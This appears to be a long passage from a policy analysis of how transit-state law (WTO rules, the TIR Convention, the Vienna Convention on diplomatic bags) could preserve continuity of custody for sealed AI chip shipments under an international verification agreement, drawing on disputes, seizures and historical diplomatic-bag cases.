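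The WCO's *Specific Annex E* also recommends that customs services accept seals applied by foreign customs, unless the seals are inadequate or insecure, or customs decide to examine the goods. The last exception makes the rule much less useful for preserving custody, because an officer who wants to look inside can cut a sound seal. The rule is also only a "recommended practice". Parties can opt out of it or decline to accept the annex at all.

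A verification seal does not qualify for this protection, because international inspectors are not a foreign customs service. It could qualify if customs in the sending country adopted the seal as their own and the transit state accepted it. The convention recommends giving such a seal the same legal protection as a national seal, so an airport worker who tampered with it could face prosecution. A customs officer could still open the seal to examine the shipment.

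The convention's General Annex, which every party must accept, may be more helpful. It requires customs to let the declarant (the person who files the customs declaration) attend an examination or send a representative, unless circumstances are exceptional. A cooperative declarant could perhaps nominate an international inspector as the representative. The inspector could not stop the search but could at least witness it for the verification body.

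These trade rules do not displace export controls. The original Kyoto Convention of 1973 (reproduced on Latvia's legal portal, Likumi.lv) left national prohibitions and restrictions unaffected, and the revised version keeps that rule.

### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

The leading case on transit and security arose from Russian restrictions on road and rail cargo. From 1 January 2016, Russia stopped cargo bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the border between Ukraine and Russia, so it had to enter Russia through Belarus instead. The cargo also had to carry identification seals, some of which used Russia's GLONASS satellite navigation system, and registration cards for use at control points on entry and exit. Six months later, Russia extended these requirements to cargo bound for Kyrgyzstan.

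In July 2016 Russia also banned road and rail transit from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan for goods normally subject to import duty, and for certain foods and farm products covered by its counter-sanctions. Either country could ask for an exception, but according to Ukraine's complaint Russia had never granted one. Rules from 2014 kept some animal and plant products from entering through Belarus.

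Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. Russia barely defended the restrictions on their merits and relied instead on Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that once it had invoked this exception, the panel had no power to examine the matter further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's use of the exception.

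The panel disagreed. Its report, published by the WTO in April 2019, says that a state cannot use Article XXI as "an incantation" to shield a measure from all scrutiny. The panel looked at the drafting history, in which an American negotiator had warned in 1947 that countries might adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". It then applied a test with several steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
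2. The state must have taken the measure during that emergency.
3. The state must explain which essential security interests are at stake. It has a good deal of freedom to define them, but must act in good faith. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the explanation has to be.
4. The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.
5. If it is, the state decides for itself whether the measure is necessary.

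Russia passed every step. It had described the emergency only vaguely, partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, but the panel found this description "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict with Ukraine was so close to war. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a prima facie case that the restrictions violated freedom of transit.

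Ukraine had also argued that the seals and registration cards were an extra burden on its traffic. The panel found that these conditions made prohibited distinctions because they applied only to cargo from Ukraine bound for particular destinations. It declined to rule on the burden argument, so the case does not settle how demanding a seal requirement may be when a state applies it to everyone.

### Would the exception cover AI chips?

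A transit state would not need the Article XXI exception for an ordinary inspection, because Article V already allows one. The exception matters if the state goes further, for example by banning AI chips from its airports, holding them for months, or opening only shipments bound for a particular country.

Malaysia has notified its permit rule to the WTO under the security exception, but that does not settle whether the exception applies. Malaysia is not at war, and the chip rivalry between the United States and China may not be a serious enough emergency. In 2022 WTO panels rejected American security arguments in disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs and over origin labels on goods from Hong Kong, because they found the international tensions were not grave enough. The United States appealed, so those rulings never became binding.

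Article XXI has other exceptions that do not require an emergency. One covers trade in goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". That exception could fit AI chips rather well, since armed forces use them and a civilian data centre can have military customers. A transit state could also claim to be carrying out its duties under the UN Charter.

If a transit state can show that one of these branches applies, the rest of the test is fairly easy to pass. The sender of a treaty shipment might object that a search was unnecessary because international inspectors had already verified every chip. Under the 2019 panel's approach, this objection would probably fail, because the transit state decides for itself whether the search is necessary and needs only a plausible link between the search and its own security.

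### Generic medicines at Schiphol

The dispute over generic medicines shows how a transit state can stop cargo without citing security. In December 2008 Dutch customs detained 570 kilograms of losartan, a blood-pressure drug, at Schiphol airport. An Indian company was sending it to Brazil. The drug was under patent in the Netherlands but not in India or Brazil. Customs held the shipment for 36 days, and it then went back to India.

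Dutch customs detained the drugs under a 2003 EU regulation that let customs hold goods suspected of infringing intellectual property rights, including goods in transit. In applying it, Dutch courts had treated goods in transit as if they had been made in the Netherlands, so a drug could infringe a Dutch patent even if no one intended to sell it there. India counted at least 19 consignments detained in the Netherlands in 2008 and 2009, 16 of them from India. In another case, customs in Frankfurt held antibiotics bound for Vanuatu for about four weeks because the generic name, amoxicillin, resembled the brand name Amoxil.

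India and Brazil filed separate WTO complaints in May 2010, relying on Article V and the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Neither case reached a panel. In July 2011, India announced an understanding with the EU, under which the EU would clarify its rules and India would hold off on requesting a panel. That December, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the manufacturing fiction in two cases about other goods. Under a new regulation, which has applied since 2014, customs should consider whether there is a substantial likelihood that medicines in transit will be diverted onto the EU market. However, the EU has since strengthened trademark owners' rights over goods in transit.

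A private company can prompt customs to detain AI chips in transit. A firm that owned a local patent on a chip or a server part could ask customs to intervene, and so could a hostile competitor with a weak claim. A treaty that dealt only with export controls would not prevent such detentions.

The settlement also suggests a possible compromise: the transit state would intervene only when there is evidence that chips will be diverted. But the EU was defending a commercial rule that it could rewrite without much embarrassment. A government that had called chips a matter of national security would find it harder to back down, and could invoke Article XXI.

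### When inspection is a duty

Sometimes a transit state has to inspect. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members must carry out the decisions of the Security Council, so it matters whether a resolution "decides" something or merely "calls upon" states to do it. The rules on North Korean cargo have moved from the second kind of wording to the first:

| Resolution | Wording | When states should inspect |
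|---|---|---|
| 1874 (2009) | Calls upon | They have reasonable grounds to suspect prohibited items |
| 2094 (2013) | Decides | They have credible information giving such grounds |
| 2270 (2016) | Decides | The cargo has a listed link to North Korea; no suspicion needed |

Resolution 2270 covers cargo linked to North Korea, including cargo that comes from or is going to the country, cargo that North Koreans have brokered, and cargo on North Korean ships. It does not define "inspect", which gives officers some room to use scanners instead of opening every box.

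These duties have no expiry date. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions, but the veto did not lift the sanctions. A weaker provision on Iran, in Resolution 1929 (2010), calls upon states to inspect suspicious cargo. It lapsed in 2016 and the UN restored it in September 2025, though Russia and China dispute that the restoration was valid.

Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other international agreement. The GATT allows for this through the UN exception in Article XXI, and the Barcelona Statute had a similar clause for the League of Nations. An AI agreement could not override Charter obligations either. If its parties promised never to open a sealed chip container, that promise would not bind them when the container had one of the listed links to North Korea.

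The conflict should be rare, because a genuine shipment from Taiwan to a declared data centre in Brazil has no such link. It could still arise if an officer received a tip that the papers were false or that a North Korean broker had arranged the freight. Article 103 applies only when two obligations actually conflict, so a government cannot use it to put its own export-control policy first. It could also help the agreement, because if the Security Council *decided* that states must respect verification seals, that duty would prevail over conflicting treaties.

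### What a WTO ruling can repair

Ukraine requested consultations with Russia on 14 September 2016, and the panel was not complete until June 2017. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records that the panel's report came out on 5 April 2019 and that WTO members adopted it three weeks later. The process took two years and seven months, even without an appeal. If Ukraine had won, Russia could have had perhaps another year to comply. In the medicines dispute, the new regulation took effect about five years after the losartan seizure.

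A similar case could now take longer or never finish. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can still file an appeal, which leaves the ruling pending indefinitely. The EU, China, Singapore, Hong Kong and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals between themselves, but the United States has not.

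Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the verification body would have to persuade one to bring a case for it. Panels cannot order a state to leave a container alone while they consider the case. Under the Barcelona Statute, by contrast, the League of Nations' advisory body on transit could issue a preliminary opinion in urgent cases, recommending temporary measures. The nearest modern equivalent is the national transit coordinator that the Trade Facilitation Agreement asks each member to try to appoint. Calling the coordinator might do more to protect a container at the airport than filing a legal complaint, but the agreement does not require the coordinator to stop a search.

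WTO remedies also apply to future conduct. A panel recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the rules, and if the state refuses, the winning state may be able to retaliate with trade restrictions. This can end a standing policy of opening every AI shipment. But if the transit state opened only one shipment, it has no measure left to withdraw, and WTO members do not normally receive compensation for past losses.

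Even compensation would not restore continuity of knowledge. A panel might find three years later that officers had no good reason to open a container, but that would not establish whether anyone altered the chips' firmware during the inspection. By then the chips would have been running for years or sitting in storage awaiting a decision. The officers' own records would be the best evidence, but the transit state might refuse to hand them over, because Article XXI also allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

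## How does the TIR system protect sealed cargo, and where does its protection stop?

Lorries with a blue-and-white TIR plate carry sealed cargo across Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, and customs officers along the way normally check the seal without opening the doors. TIR stands for *Transports Internationaux Routiers*, or international road transport. A small group of European countries started the system in 1949, when a load could face inspection at every border it crossed. Unlike WTO transit rules, the 1975 TIR Convention now in force requires transit states to accept each other's customs seals and officers to record any opening.

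The United Nations' official membership record for the TIR Convention, *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods*, lists 79 parties, including the EU, China, India, the United States and, since January 2026, Brazil. The convention was meant to make it easier to carry goods across borders by road. Its safeguards mainly protect customs duties and taxes, so some of them fall short of what a verification body would need.

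### One container from Frankfurt to Almaty

Suppose a haulier is taking AI servers from a warehouse in Frankfurt to a data centre in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The lorry leaves the EU through Bulgaria, crosses Türkiye, Georgia and Azerbaijan, and takes a ferry over the Caspian Sea. Every country on this route is a party to the TIR Convention.

A container must be approved before it can be used for TIR transport. UNECE's *TIR Handbook* (2018), a guide from the UN commission that administers the convention, explains that nobody should be able to get inside an approved container without leaving visible traces or breaking the seal. The seal protects only the doors, so a thief can still cut through the roof, but the damage should show. HMRC's *Transport Internationaux Routiers (TIR)*, the British customs authority's guidance, adds that the container must have no concealed spaces and that officers must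 be able to reach every space that could hold goods. An approved container carries a plate showing its status, and the approval is valid in every party to the convention.

The haulier also needs a carnet, a booklet that serves as both the customs declaration and proof of a financial guarantee. IRU, the world road transport organisation in Geneva, prints the carnets, and national transport associations issue them to hauliers whom the authorities have approved. A carnet is valid for one journey. It contains pairs of tear-off vouchers describing the goods, each with a counterfoil that stays in the booklet. The journey then goes as follows:

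1. Customs officers in Frankfurt compare the carnet with the export papers and may examine the servers. They seal the container, write the seal number in the carnet and tear out the first voucher.
2. Bulgarian officers at the EU's external border check the seal and tear out the second voucher, which goes back to Frankfurt. If the two vouchers match and nobody has noted a problem, customs "discharges" the operation, meaning it accepts that this part of the journey ended properly.
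3. Officers in Türkiye, Georgia and Azerbaijan do the same with a pair of vouchers for each country, one on entry and one on exit.
4. Officers at the Kazakh border check the seal again. Officers in Almaty remove it, and the servers go through the normal import procedure.

Customs officers would check the seal at eight border posts between Frankfurt and Almaty, but on a normal journey none of them would open the container.

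The TIR system's protection depends on the inspection at departure, which UNECE says must be "stringent and complete". Its handbook warns of smugglers who load cigarettes, declare them as wallpaper and replace them with wallpaper on the way. Others have forged the departure office's stamps and seals, or taken out carnets for journeys within a single country just to get genuine customs seals. A verification body would face a similar problem if its inspectors sealed the wrong servers in Frankfurt, because officials at all eight border checks would still find the seal intact.

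### Who pays if the goods disappear?

A transit state that lets untaxed goods through could lose revenue if the haulier sells them on the way. The guarantee reduces this risk. If the servers vanished in Georgia, Georgian customs would first try to collect the import duties and taxes from the haulier or whoever else owed them. If that failed, the Georgian transport association would have to pay, up to a limit, so customs would not have to pursue a foreign insurer. The association would then recover the money through IRU's international guarantee chain.

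The convention gives customs up to a year to tell the association that something went wrong, or two years if someone falsified the papers. Customs then has up to two more years to claim payment, and the association has three months to pay. These deadlines are workable for collecting taxes but too long for a verification body looking for missing chips.

The recommended limit of €100,000 per carnet is low for AI servers. At a value-added tax rate of 20 percent, the 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 would carry about $2.4 million in tax, roughly twenty times the limit. Customs officers cannot demand a further deposit to cover the difference, but they can order an escort in special cases. UNECE lists the amount of tax at risk among the factors officers should consider when deciding this. A container of AI servers might therefore travel under escort, but this would leave the seal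 intact.

Even an unlimited guarantee would cover only taxes. If someone stole the servers, the payment would compensate Georgia for lost revenue, but the verification body would still be missing its chips. If someone altered the servers instead, for example by changing their firmware, probably no payment would be due, because all 30 would leave Georgia on time, the vouchers would match and customs would discharge the operation.

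### When may officers open the container?

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 28 May 2009* (2009) reproduces the convention with amendments up to June 2022. The latest changes, set out in the European Union's *Amendments to the Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They extend vehicle certificates from two years to three and add a procedure for disputes over guarantees, but leave the rules on seals and examinations alone. Those rules are:

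| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 5 | As a general rule, customs offices en route do not examine goods in sealed vehicles or containers. They may do so "in exceptional cases, and particularly when irregularity is suspected", to prevent abuses. |
| 22 | As a general rule, customs offices en route accept other parties' intact customs seals, except when examining goods under Article 5. They may add their own seals if control requirements make it necessary. Accepted seals have the same legal protection as national ones. |
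| 23 | Customs may not require an escort at the carrier's expense, or an examination en route, "except in special cases". |
| 24 | Officers who examine a load must record the new seals and the controls they carried out. The entry goes on the vouchers and counterfoils for their own country and on all remaining vouchers. |
| 25 | If seals break en route in other circumstances, or goods suffer damage while the seals hold, the authorities complete a "certified report" in the carnet. |
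| 26 | The TIR procedure is suspended in a state that is not a party. It resumes in the next party if the seals are intact. If they are not, customs may still accept the carnet under Article 25. |
| 35 | For heavy or bulky goods, officers who have to break seals or remove identifying marks must record the new ones. |
| 47 | The convention does not prevent national restrictions and controls on grounds such as public security or public health. |

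Article 5 restricts officers more than ordinary customs law does, but its exception is broad. It gives suspicion only as an example of an exceptional case, so an officer could apparently examine a load without suspecting anything. The convention's explanatory note says that spot checks should be "very limited in number" but gives no figure.

Carriers can also ask customs to examine a load if they suspect that something has gone wrong on the way. According to UNECE, customs should agree unless the request seems unjustified, and the carrier pays. This helps a carrier who notices a scratched seal, but a dishonest one could use it to have the cargo lawfully opened at a border post where he has friends among the officials.

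Of the exceptions in Article 47, the one for public security matters most for AI chips. A transit state that treats chips as a security concern can apply its export controls to a TIR container as it would to any other. HMRC tells traders that goods under a carnet face the same prohibitions and restrictions as other imports and exports. A rule like Malaysia's permit requirement, and a search to enforce it, would therefore probably be compatible with the convention.

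Officers who search for security reasons still seem to have a duty to record the search. Article 24 applies whenever customs authorities examine a load, whatever their reason. It does not mention police or intelligence services, but if they broke the seal, Article 25 would apply and someone would have to complete the certified report. An agency that wanted to keep its search secret would presumably avoid the report, and would then have to forge the original seal or send the container on with a seal number that did not match the carnet.

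How hard that forgery would be depends on the country of departure. UNECE's *WCO guidelines on Customs seals* (2004), a note by the convention's secretariat, states that the convention sets no standards for seals and leaves them to national customs services. Governments had been wary of adding demanding requirements that might slow traffic. A transit state therefore has to accept any intact seal from another party, even a poor one. Poor seals are tolerable for ordinary cargo such as furniture, but a body verifying chip shipments would have to specify its own.

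A sender can do little about an unjustified search. A party to the convention can take a dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but China, India, Russia and about ten other states have opted out of arbitration. In 2013 Russia's customs service began demanding national guarantees on top of the carnet, although Article 4 rules out further deposits, and this disrupted TIR traffic into the country for many months. Governments can eventually settle a dispute about money like that one, but neither a tribunal nor a WTO panel could restore the evidence that a seal provided before it was broken.

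### How often do officers examine TIR cargo?

There seems to be no public figure for how often customs officers examine cargo sealed under TIR. The convention's wording and the official guidance both suggest that examinations are uncommon, and HMRC describes a seal check as the minimum that officers must do. But these sources describe the rules, and practice at the border may differ.

"Exceptional" inspections could also be numerous. Hauliers used around 1.5 million carnets a year in the mid-2010s. If officers had examined just 1 percent of those loads, they would have opened about 15,000 a year.

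Officers have to note each examination in the carnet, and used carnets go back through the national associations to IRU, so much of the evidence must exist on paper and somebody could count the entries. The count would still be a weak guide to how often officers would examine AI chips. IRU reports that four lorries on a recent trial across the Caspian were carrying cotton, juice, water and confectionery, and a customs officer might well take more interest in $12 million worth of servers than in goods like these.

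### The electronic version

In the electronic system, eTIR, customs services exchange data instead of stamping a booklet. The convention defines eTIR as the "functional equivalent" of the carnet. Annex 11, the legal basis for eTIR, has been in force since 2021, but Switzerland has not accepted it.

eTIR is spreading slowly. IRU's *Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan complete first eTIR operations* (2026) reports that the two countries exchanged their first eTIR shipments in May 2026. IRU's *Turkic states reinforce support for digital TIR* says that by October eTIR was operating on several corridors linking them with Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, while Türkiye and Kazakhstan were preparing to start. Links with Europe and China were also in preparation, so the container from Frankfurt would still need a paper carnet.

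For a verification body, the main advantage of an electronic record would be speed. With a paper carnet, the recipient learns of an examination in Georgia only when the lorry arrives in Almaty. An electronic record could arrive within minutes, while the container was still at the border and someone could ask questions. But the system exists to share data among customs services, hauliers and guarantors, so the verification body would need to be given access. It would also have to rely on the officer to enter the record truthfully.

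### Where AI chips do not fit

The Frankfurt lorry's journey did not include the hardest part, getting the servers to Frankfurt. The TIR Convention applies only if some part of the journey is by road, and only to transport "without intermediate reloading". The first condition is easy to meet, because a lorry usually takes the cargo to or from the airport. HMRC confirms that the container may travel by air for the rest of the journey.

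Reloading is a bigger obstacle. Airlines usually carry servers on pallets or in light containers shaped to fit the aircraft, and airport workers then transfer the crates to a lorry. If the crates change containers, the TIR journey can start only after the transfer, with a new customs seal. A haulier could avoid this by using an approved container that fits on both the aircraft and the lorry, but the TIR procedure would continue through an airport only if customs there could process the carnet.

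A TIR journey also has to begin in a party to the TIR Convention, and Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, is not a party. Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, Thailand and Vietnam are not parties either. China is a party but has excluded Hong Kong. Of the Asian and Gulf hubs most likely to handle chips by air, the United Arab Emirates is the main one in the system. Membership does not guarantee that TIR operates in practice. UNECE counted 73 parties in 2018, but the system was operating in only 60 countries.

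Under Article 26, if a container crosses a state outside the convention, the TIR procedure stops at the border and resumes on the other side. In between, officers have no duty under the convention to accept the seal or to record an examination. If the seal arrives broken, the next party to the convention may still let the journey continue, so the customs procedure can resume after a gap that would end continuity of knowledge. The same applies when a container crosses a party that has no approved guaranteeing association.

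The convention could also fail to preserve continuity of knowledge even when everyone follows it. Suppose Georgian officers cut the Frankfurt seal, spend an afternoon with the servers, fit a Georgian seal and record its number. Azerbaijani officers would normally accept the new seal, and the container would reach Almaty with its papers in order. Article 24 requires the officers to give particulars of the "controls carried out", but not to say how long the container was open, who was there or which crates they opened. If they take samples, they must describe them in the carnet, but they do not have to describe anything they added to the shipment.

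The tax rule in Article 37 of the convention would work especially badly for chips. If nobody can establish where an irregularity took place, the rule treats it as having happened in the country that detected it. This is practical for taxes, because some country has to collect them. In an AI agreement, the state with the most careful inspectors would be blamed for tampering that could have happened anywhere on the route, which would discourage other states from inspecting closely.

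The rules on approved containers could also restrict features meant to make a container harder to break into. A second wall with sensors behind it could count as a concealed space, and a locked inner vault could keep officers from reaching part of the interior. In either case, the container might lose its approval. Protection built into the crates would be easier to reconcile with the convention, because these rules govern the container and not the packaging of the goods, but an officer examining the load could still ask to open the crates.

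### What is worth copying

Mutual acceptance of seals is the most obvious feature to borrow. It requires an officer to justify opening a container, which ordinary customs law often lets him do routinely. Article 19 may also allow verification seals to be used within the existing system, because it lets "duly authorised persons" fix customs seals under the responsibility of the customs service at departure. German customs could perhaps authorise an international inspector in Frankfurt, making the inspector's seal legally a German customs seal. Every party on the route would then generally have to accept it, whereas the Revised Kyoto Convention only recommends such acceptance. This is an inference from the text, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it. The exceptions for examinations would still apply.

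The TIR system's advance approval of containers is also worth copying. Engineers can settle questions about hinges and roof panels months before a shipment, so a border officer only has to look for the approval plate. A chip agreement could approve crates and racks in the same way, and set a standard for seals, which the TIR Convention lacks.

The mandatory record may be the most valuable of the three. Officers write it during the inspection and must also mark the remaining vouchers, so a copy travels with the container. The recipient therefore has some evidence even if the transit state later refuses to release its files, as it might in a WTO dispute. A chip agreement would need a fuller entry that lists the opening and closing times, the names of those present and the crates they opened.

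The financial guarantee would be harder to adapt to AI chips. TIR works partly because a transit state that leaves a sealed container unopened risks little more than some tax revenue, much of which it can usually recover. With AI chips, the state may be worried about weapons, sanctions or a rival's military, and a transport association cannot insure it against those risks.

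## Could AI chips travel with the immunity of a diplomatic bag?

Customs officers may open a TIR container in exceptional cases, but they may not open a diplomatic bag at all, even with good reason to think it contains something illegal. Governments use these bags to send papers and equipment to their embassies under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The United Nations' official record of the treaty's membership, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, lists 193 parties, including China, the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If AI chips could travel as diplomatic bags, an agreement on chips would hardly need new rules for transit states.

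### A ban without exceptions

Article 27 of the convention covers the bag, and IHRDA, an African human rights institute, reproduces its text. Paragraph 3 reads in full, "The diplomatic bag shall not be opened or detained." Paragraph 4 requires the sender to mark the packages visibly as a diplomatic bag and limits the contents to "diplomatic documents or articles intended for official use". The bag can be a crate or a shipping container, as long as the sender marks and seals it properly. A courier may carry it, or the sender may entrust it to the captain of a commercial aircraft.

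Article 40, also in IHRDA's copy, requires transit states to treat a diplomatic bag as inviolable, just as the receiving state must. This means they may not open, search or detain it. The duty applies even if bad weather forces the aircraft to land in a country that was not on its route. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement contains no similar duty.

The drafters knew that governments might abuse this protection. Eileen Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009), an introduction for the UN's legal library, explains that earlier custom let a state challenge a suspicious bag. The sender could then take it back unopened or let officials of both states inspect it together. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, debated at length whether to keep this right to challenge, then dropped it.

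Nelson (1988), in *"Opening" Pandora's Box*, describes a proposal to put the rule on contents before the ban on opening. Most members of the commission feared that this order would make the bag's protection seem to depend on lawful contents, so they kept the two rules in separate paragraphs, with the ban first. A sender who fills a bag with contraband therefore breaks the convention, but the other state must still leave the bag shut.

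At the 1961 conference, Ghana proposed that a sender should be able to withdraw a suspect bag unopened. Delegates rejected this by 43 votes to 8. An amendment that would have let the receiving state demand a withdrawal lost by 37 votes to 22. Grigory Tunkin, the Soviet delegate, argued that a state could use this power to block communications at any time, whether its suspicions were genuine or invented. Nelson adds that officers can find out whether a bag's contents are lawful only by examining it, so they would have to examine lawful bags too.

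Consular bags have weaker protection, because governments expected them to carry less sensitive material. Under a separate 1963 convention, officials of the receiving state who have "serious reason to believe" that a consular bag contains something improper may ask a representative of the sending state to open it in their presence. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back unopened.

A few governments have tried to apply a similar rule to diplomatic bags. Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia joined the 1961 convention on condition that they could ask for a suspicious bag to be opened or sent home. Bahrain and Qatar reserved a right to open bags themselves in some circumstances. Australia, Japan and the Soviet Union were among those that objected. Malaysia and Singapore made no such reservation, but Qatar's capital, Doha, is a large cargo hub, so even a genuine diplomatic bag may be safer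 on some routes than on others.

### Rome, St James's Square and Stansted

The best-known abuses of the bag involved people and guns. In 1964 officials in Rome opened an Egyptian bag and found a drugged man inside. Denza's *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (2020) calls him a suspected spy, and Just Security's *What's in a Bag?* identifies him as an Israeli-Moroccan citizen.

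On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in St James's Square, London, fired at demonstrators and killed a policewoman, Yvonne Fletcher. A month earlier, a minister had admitted to Parliament that the government could not rule out that weapons were entering the country in diplomatic bags (Hansard, 1984). Britain broke off relations, and the Libyans left ten days after the shooting. Officials questioned them and searched them electronically, but according to an account reproduced by the international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, nobody searched or scanned their bags. Denza treats it as established that a bag carried weapons. Nelson reports only that British intelligence officials believed the gun had left the country that way, and since nobody opened the bags, it was probably impossible to know more.

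Less than three months later, kidnappers seized Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister, in London and tried to fly him to Lagos as cargo. This happened on 5 July 1984, according to the home secretary's statement to Parliament the next day (Hansard, 1984). Just Security wrongly dates it to 1983, the year of the coup Dikko had fled. The BBC's *The foiled Nigerian kidnap plot* reports that Dikko and an anaesthetist were in one crate and two more of the kidnappers were in another, though Denza mentions only one crate.

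Accounts also differ on whether the cargo was a diplomatic bag. Just Security cites reports that Dikko's crate carried the right marking. But Charles Morrow, the customs officer on duty at Stansted airport, recalled in the Nigerian news site TheCable that the crates had no such marking and lacked the right paperwork. Denza and Nelson agree that the official seals were missing, so British officials could open the crates without breaking the convention. If the kidnappers had added a seal and a label, they could have claimed protection under Article 27. A crate large enough for two people can also hold a server, and a transit state may well have the Stansted case in mind when asked to leave such crates shut.

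### May a state X-ray a bag?

The drafters of the 1961 Vienna Convention had not considered electronic scanning. The British government later took the view that scanning was lawful, because Article 27 bans only opening or detaining the bag. But Britain did not use this power at first. In November 1984 a minister told Parliament that officials checked only the external marks on incoming bags (Hansard, 1984). Nelson notes that Britain led the protests when Kuwait began scanning bags that year. By 1986 the government had said it was ready to scan a particular bag if the suspicion was strong enough but, according to Hansard (1986), it would not disclose whether it had ever done so.

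The United States and Canada consider scanning a diplomatic bag unlawful. The United States regards an X-ray as the electronic equivalent of opening the bag. A good machine can make some printed pages legible through the packaging, because the ink contains metal, and it may reveal what kind of cipher equipment an embassy uses. In the 1980s, lawyers from developing countries also objected that their governments often could not afford the machines, so scanning would expose their bags without letting them scan anyone else's.

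Supporters of scanning reply that the convention protects communications, not everything in the bag. Italy and the Netherlands made similar arguments in the 1980s. Just Security's essay agrees, concluding that a superficial scan is lawful if it can reveal an obvious abuse without compromising official correspondence. This seems a reasonable reading of the convention, but the sender has to trust the state operating the scanner to use a low setting.

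The International Law Commission tried to settle the matter in Article 28 of its *Draft articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (1989), which would have made the bag "exempt from examination directly or through electronic or other technical devices". Officers could still have checked the labels, and used sniffer dogs if they suspected drugs. The draft kept the weaker rule for consular bags and expressly let transit states apply it.

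The draft never became a convention, which Denza blames on the commission's attempt to give nearly all official bags a similar, high level of protection. Canada, France, the United States and other Western governments opposed this because they thought the existing differences in protection were deliberate and sensible. Just Security puts more weight on disagreement over how far the bag's inviolability should extend. The talks deadlocked in 1992, and in 1995 the UN General Assembly ended its work on the draft without calling a conference.

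Countries still differ on whether to scan diplomatic bags. A Just Security survey of 55 countries found that 28 do not scan them, 21 scan all of them and 6 have more flexible policies, such as skipping the scan if the sender provides a written list of contents. The 21 countries that scan every bag are hard to reconcile with Denza's view that draft Article 28 correctly reflected state practice. The list of countries is unpublished, so a shipper cannot use the survey to learn what to expect in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur.

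The survey also concerns bags that enter a country without a courier, but states more widely accept electronic screening of bags that are leaving, because of the danger to aircraft. A crate that changes planes at a hub also leaves the country, so it might go through an X-ray machine even if customs officers respected its immunity.

AI chips could tolerate X-ray scanning better than embassy papers can. An embassy needs its papers to stay secret, while a verification body mainly needs to know that nobody has touched the chips, and an X-ray leaves the seal intact. The image might still reveal the design of a monitoring device.

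### Would AI chips qualify?

The commission's examples of permitted contents include official letters, coding equipment, radios, office materials, books and films. Denza adds photocopiers. An AI server for an embassy's own translation work would probably qualify as an article for official use, but one that a company bought for its data centre would not. Government ownership would help only a little, because the commission defined the bag by its use for communications between a government and its embassies, consulates and delegations, which do not include national laboratories.

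A government could send the chips in a diplomatic bag anyway. In the commission's view, a marked bag keeps its status even if its contents are improper, so officers would still have to leave it alone. But the sender would be violating the convention that protects the bag, so an agreement meant to build trust between rivals could hardly make this its standard procedure.

It is also unclear which government would send the bag. Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan ships a rack to an American company's data centre in Brazil. Taiwan is not a party to the convention, and Brazil is not among the roughly one dozen states that have formal diplomatic relations with it. The United States could address the rack to its own embassy in Brasília, but somebody would then have to drive it from the embassy to the data centre without immunity.

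Even if the paperwork could be arranged, a diplomatic bag would protect the sending state from inspection. That state chooses the contents, seals the bag and can open it at any time, but nobody else can, including a verification body. A government could therefore hide 50 extra chips in the bag or alter the firmware on the way. Any immunity for chips should start only after inspectors have checked the contents and fitted their own seal. International organisations can have their own bags, as the UN does, so the verification body would be a more suitable sender than any government.

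Size is less of an obstacle, because the convention sets no limit and the commission dropped a proposal that would have required states to agree on one. The U.S. Department of State's *Containers* (2007), part of its handbook on diplomatic mail, recognises no limits except those imposed by host governments. Under the department's *Courier Duties* (2005), an open pallet cannot be a diplomatic pouch, the American term for a bag, but a whole air-cargo container can if staff with security clearances load it in a secure place and seal it.

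Host governments sometimes object to large bags. The Soviet Union once sent a sealed nine-ton truck to Switzerland and claimed the whole truck as a diplomatic bag. Nelson reports that the Swiss, who considered 450 pounds (about 200 kg) the maximum, refused to accept it. The truck went on to the Soviet embassy in Bonn, where workers unloaded more than 200 crates and stamped each as a separate bag. An eight-chip H100 server, at around 130 kg, would be within the Swiss limit, but a GB200 NVL72 rack weighs well over a tonne.

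### Would a transit state agree?

Governments respect diplomatic bags largely because they send their own. A state that opens a foreign bag can expect other states to open its bags, and Denza considers this an effective sanction. According to Nelson, the US State Department sent or received more than 95,000 bags in the last nine months of 1987. It opposed a congressional bill aimed at preventing misuse of the bag because other countries could have applied the same measures to American bags.

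Chip shipments lack this symmetry. Taiwan and a few other places would send most of the chips, while a hub such as Doha would mostly handle other countries' shipments. If Qatari officers opened one, Qatar would have few shipments of its own that other states could open in retaliation.

A better comparison may be the radio transmitters that embassies wanted in 1961. Only technologically advanced states operated them at the time, and other governments worried about misuse. As a compromise, Article 27 allows an embassy to install a transmitter only with the receiving state's consent. Transit states would probably want something similar for chips, such as the right to approve each route or shipment in advance.

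States that granted this immunity would also give up the power to search shipments, which Malaysia recently used to seize AI servers declared as ordinary components. A government that has made such a seizure will not easily accept a label instead of searching the shipment.

Even if a government agreed, its airport staff might not comply. Crawley, a former writer for the US Bureau of Diplomatic Security, notes that not every airport security officer knows the rules on diplomatic pouches or is willing to follow them.

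### Which rules could a chip agreement borrow?
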